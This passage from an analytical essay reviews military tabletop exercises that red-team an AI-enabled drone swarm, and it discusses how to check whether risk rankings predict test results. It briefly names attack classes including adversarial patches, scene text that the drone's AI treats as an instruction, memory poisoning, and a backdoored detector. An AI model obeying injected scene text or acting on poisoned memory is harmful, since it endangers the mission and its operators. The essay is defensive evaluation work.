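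This was also a single exercise, run by researchers who were demonstrating a method, and its outcomes were judged without testing the attacks. Walsh and colleagues do not report who played on the teams, how long they had or who decided whether an attack succeeded. They have published slides but apparently no fuller paper. The 48% success rate therefore describes one discussion and should not be used to estimate how often attacks on drone swarms work.

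### Most of the attacks were not on the model

The list of attacks may be more useful than the success rate. Walsh and colleagues name 20 of the 21 attacks, but most of the names are only a few words long, so the grouping below is approximate.

| Target | Attacks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, navigation and flight | 8 | Very thin wires in the drone's path, mirrors that mislead its laser sensor, loss of GPS |
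| AI models | 5 | Adversarial patches, images that cause false alerts, text in the scene that the AI treats as an instruction |
| Rules for investigating | 2 | Ambiguous signals, triggering investigations by two drones at once |
| Radio links and computing | 2 | Jamming, flooding the network |
| Identification of friendly forces | 1 | Disguise |
| Battery | 1 | Draining it |
| Operator's attention | 1 | Too many alerts from across the swarm |

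Half of the named attacks targeted sensors, navigation, flight, the battery or the operator's attention, and only a quarter targeted a model directly. An opposing force that discussed only patches would have missed most of the attacks.

Other researchers at the same institute had already criticised red teams for this kind of narrowness. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none described scanning the surrounding system or exploiting its ordinary software. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. Military red teams publish little, so these papers may not represent their work.

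Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers use whichever weakness is easiest, whether or not it counts as an AI problem. The lured drone is a good example. They also point out that components which are secure individually can be vulnerable in combination, while a system with the right controls can be secure despite an insecure component. For instance, operators who keep checking the road would protect the example mission even if its detector had a backdoor.

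Some people argue instead that AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own red teams, bug bounties and centres for reporting flaws. Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, an attacker can combine their weaknesses. Their reply is more convincing for a tabletop exercise, because the exercise examines a mission, which can fail through a weakness in the AI or in the other software. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also calls for looking beyond the narrow technical focus of current practice, and DARPA (2025) noted that most academic work had ignored the full system around the model and the attacks that are possible in the physical world.

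When nobody can patch an AI weakness, Sinha and colleagues recommend recording it as a class and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability. The analysis table's identifiers already allow this. M5A2 can stand for printed patterns in general, with a new variant for each way of designing one, so that the program doesn't close the whole class after defeating one pattern.

### What the wargame left out

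None of the 20 named attacks clearly involves poisoning training data or extracting a model, although Walsh and colleagues mention poisoned training data in their introduction. One attack would poison the language model's memory with false alarms, but this changes what the agent remembers during operation, not what it learned in training.

A likely reason is that the teams' diagram of the system begins with a finished vision model. It shows the operator, the agent, the sensors and the flight controls, but no one who collects images, labels them or trains the model. Red was also looking for unsafe actions during a patrol, which made an attack several months earlier easy to overlook. Analysts could fix this by drawing the training process as another control loop. For the example drone, the program office would be a controller, and "approves a new version that contains a backdoor" would be an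 unsafe control action.

A cyber tabletop, however, might have missed attacks that the wargame found. The Department of War defines its exercise as exploring the effects of "cyber offensive operations" on a mission. Its sample rules would exclude jamming, including GPS loss caused by enemy jamming, and might also exclude wires and mirrors. Luring the drone also involved no intrusion, so a strict control team might have excluded the wargame's clearest success. The test suggested earlier for roof patches would include it, because the drone would keep to its route if its automatic investigation were switched off.

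The wargame also produced no likelihood or impact scores, so it offers no evidence on whether people can rank attacks on AI correctly.

### Exercises about responding to an attack

The best-known tabletop exercises on AI security had a different purpose, which was to rehearse how companies and governments would work together after an attack on an AI system. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, held two of them in 2024. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports that the first lasted four hours and brought more than 50 AI experts to Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir took part. An official told Axios that the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at each company when an incident happens.

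According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the second exercise tested a draft playbook for sharing information about such incidents. Participants included critical infrastructure operators who were adding AI to their systems. The objectives of both exercises concern response plans, communication and resilience, not ranking design weaknesses or deciding which ones engineers should test.

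An exercise of this kind would still help the drone program prepare for losing a drone with the detector aboard. A half-day rehearsal could show whether the developer, the program office and the other units that use the model know whom to call, but not whether a patch designed using the stolen model would fool the detector.

The U.S. Army has also held AI tabletops, though the name could easily mislead a planner looking for precedents. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes a first exercise in September 2025 with about 15 chief executives, and then a second. Officials used the second to learn how AI could secure the Army's networks, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). Participants also discussed how to lure and manipulate an enemy's AI agents, which is close to what red did to the drone.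 But Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, told reporters that the Army was "in the very nascent stage" of working out how to defend its own AI.

### Do the rankings predict test results?

No public study appears to compare the risk rankings from cyber tabletop exercises with what testers later found, even for weapons without AI. The method is more than ten years old, so the data for such a study should exist. A 2016 conference briefing published by NDIA lists the tabletop as "an effective tool to prioritize Risks for testing" among its lessons learned. That may be right, but it is practitioners' opinion rather than a measured result.

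In 2018, GAO reported that operational testers routinely found mission-critical vulnerabilities in weapons under development, while program officials believed the same weapons were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. GAO was not assessing tabletop exercises, which are meant partly to correct such overconfidence. But program officials help staff these exercises and could bring the same overconfidence to them.

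The most direct attempt to measure the exercise's accuracy is a Lockheed Martin paper, *A Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process* (Lardieri, Harrison and colleagues, 2024). It proposes two measures. "Power" reflects how many of the attacks listed in the exercise turn out to be real threats, and "coverage" compares the list with all the threats that later testing finds. Lardieri helped create the cyber tabletop.

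Suppose an exercise lists 40 attacks. Testers try all of them, confirm 18, and find 27 threats that nobody had listed, for a total of 45. The power is 18/40, or 45%. Coverage is 40/45, or 89%, if every listed attack counts, but 18/45, or 40%, if only the confirmed ones do. Lardieri and colleagues note that their version of coverage can exceed 100% when many listed attacks prove harmless, so it seems to count every listed attack. A program should count only confirmed attacks, because otherwise a team could raise its coverage by listing more attacks that don't work.

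Lardieri and colleagues expected a good exercise to find most of the threats, and thought its power might often be as high as 100%. They had no results to support this and could not calculate either measure for past exercises. They promised to include data from future exercises in a later publication, which does not appear to have come out.

Data from penetration tests show another difficulty. On one major defense program, testers made about 1,340 findings in 26 weeks, and the last 10% cost ten times as much as the first 10%. A tabletop exercise that runs for three seven-hour days and spends 20 minutes on each attack can cover only 63 attacks. One row in the analysis table might therefore correspond to dozens of findings, and someone has to decide how to match them before calculating anything. The list of findings is also incomplete, since testers miss threats too.

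Neither measure shows whether the ranking was right. To check that, testers have to try some of the attacks that ranked low, perhaps a few picked at random, but programs have little reason to pay for this once they have accepted those risks. Suppose testers tried the ten attacks with the highest likelihood scores and ten with low ones, and six of the first group worked but only one of the second. The scores would then probably have some predictive value, because a split at least that favourable would occur only about three times in 100 if they were unrelated to success. Impact scores need a separate check, in which testers carry out the attack and measure how much of the mission the unit can still do.

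For the example drone, testers would have to fly the version of the detector that the teams scored as well as the current one.

One program will never have enough AI attacks to judge its own rankings, so several would need to pool their results. They might have done this through the Defense Department's Measure and Share Initiative. ITEA's *2023 Cybersecurity Tech Program abstract descriptions* (2023), from a professional association for testers, describes the initiative's aim as measuring how well cyber testing works and sharing the results at the appropriate classification level. The initiative started with a secure system for storing test plans, system models and results. If programs also stored their analysis tables there, an analyst with the right clearance could compare scores with outcomes across many weapons and see whether the teams do worse when the target is an AI model.
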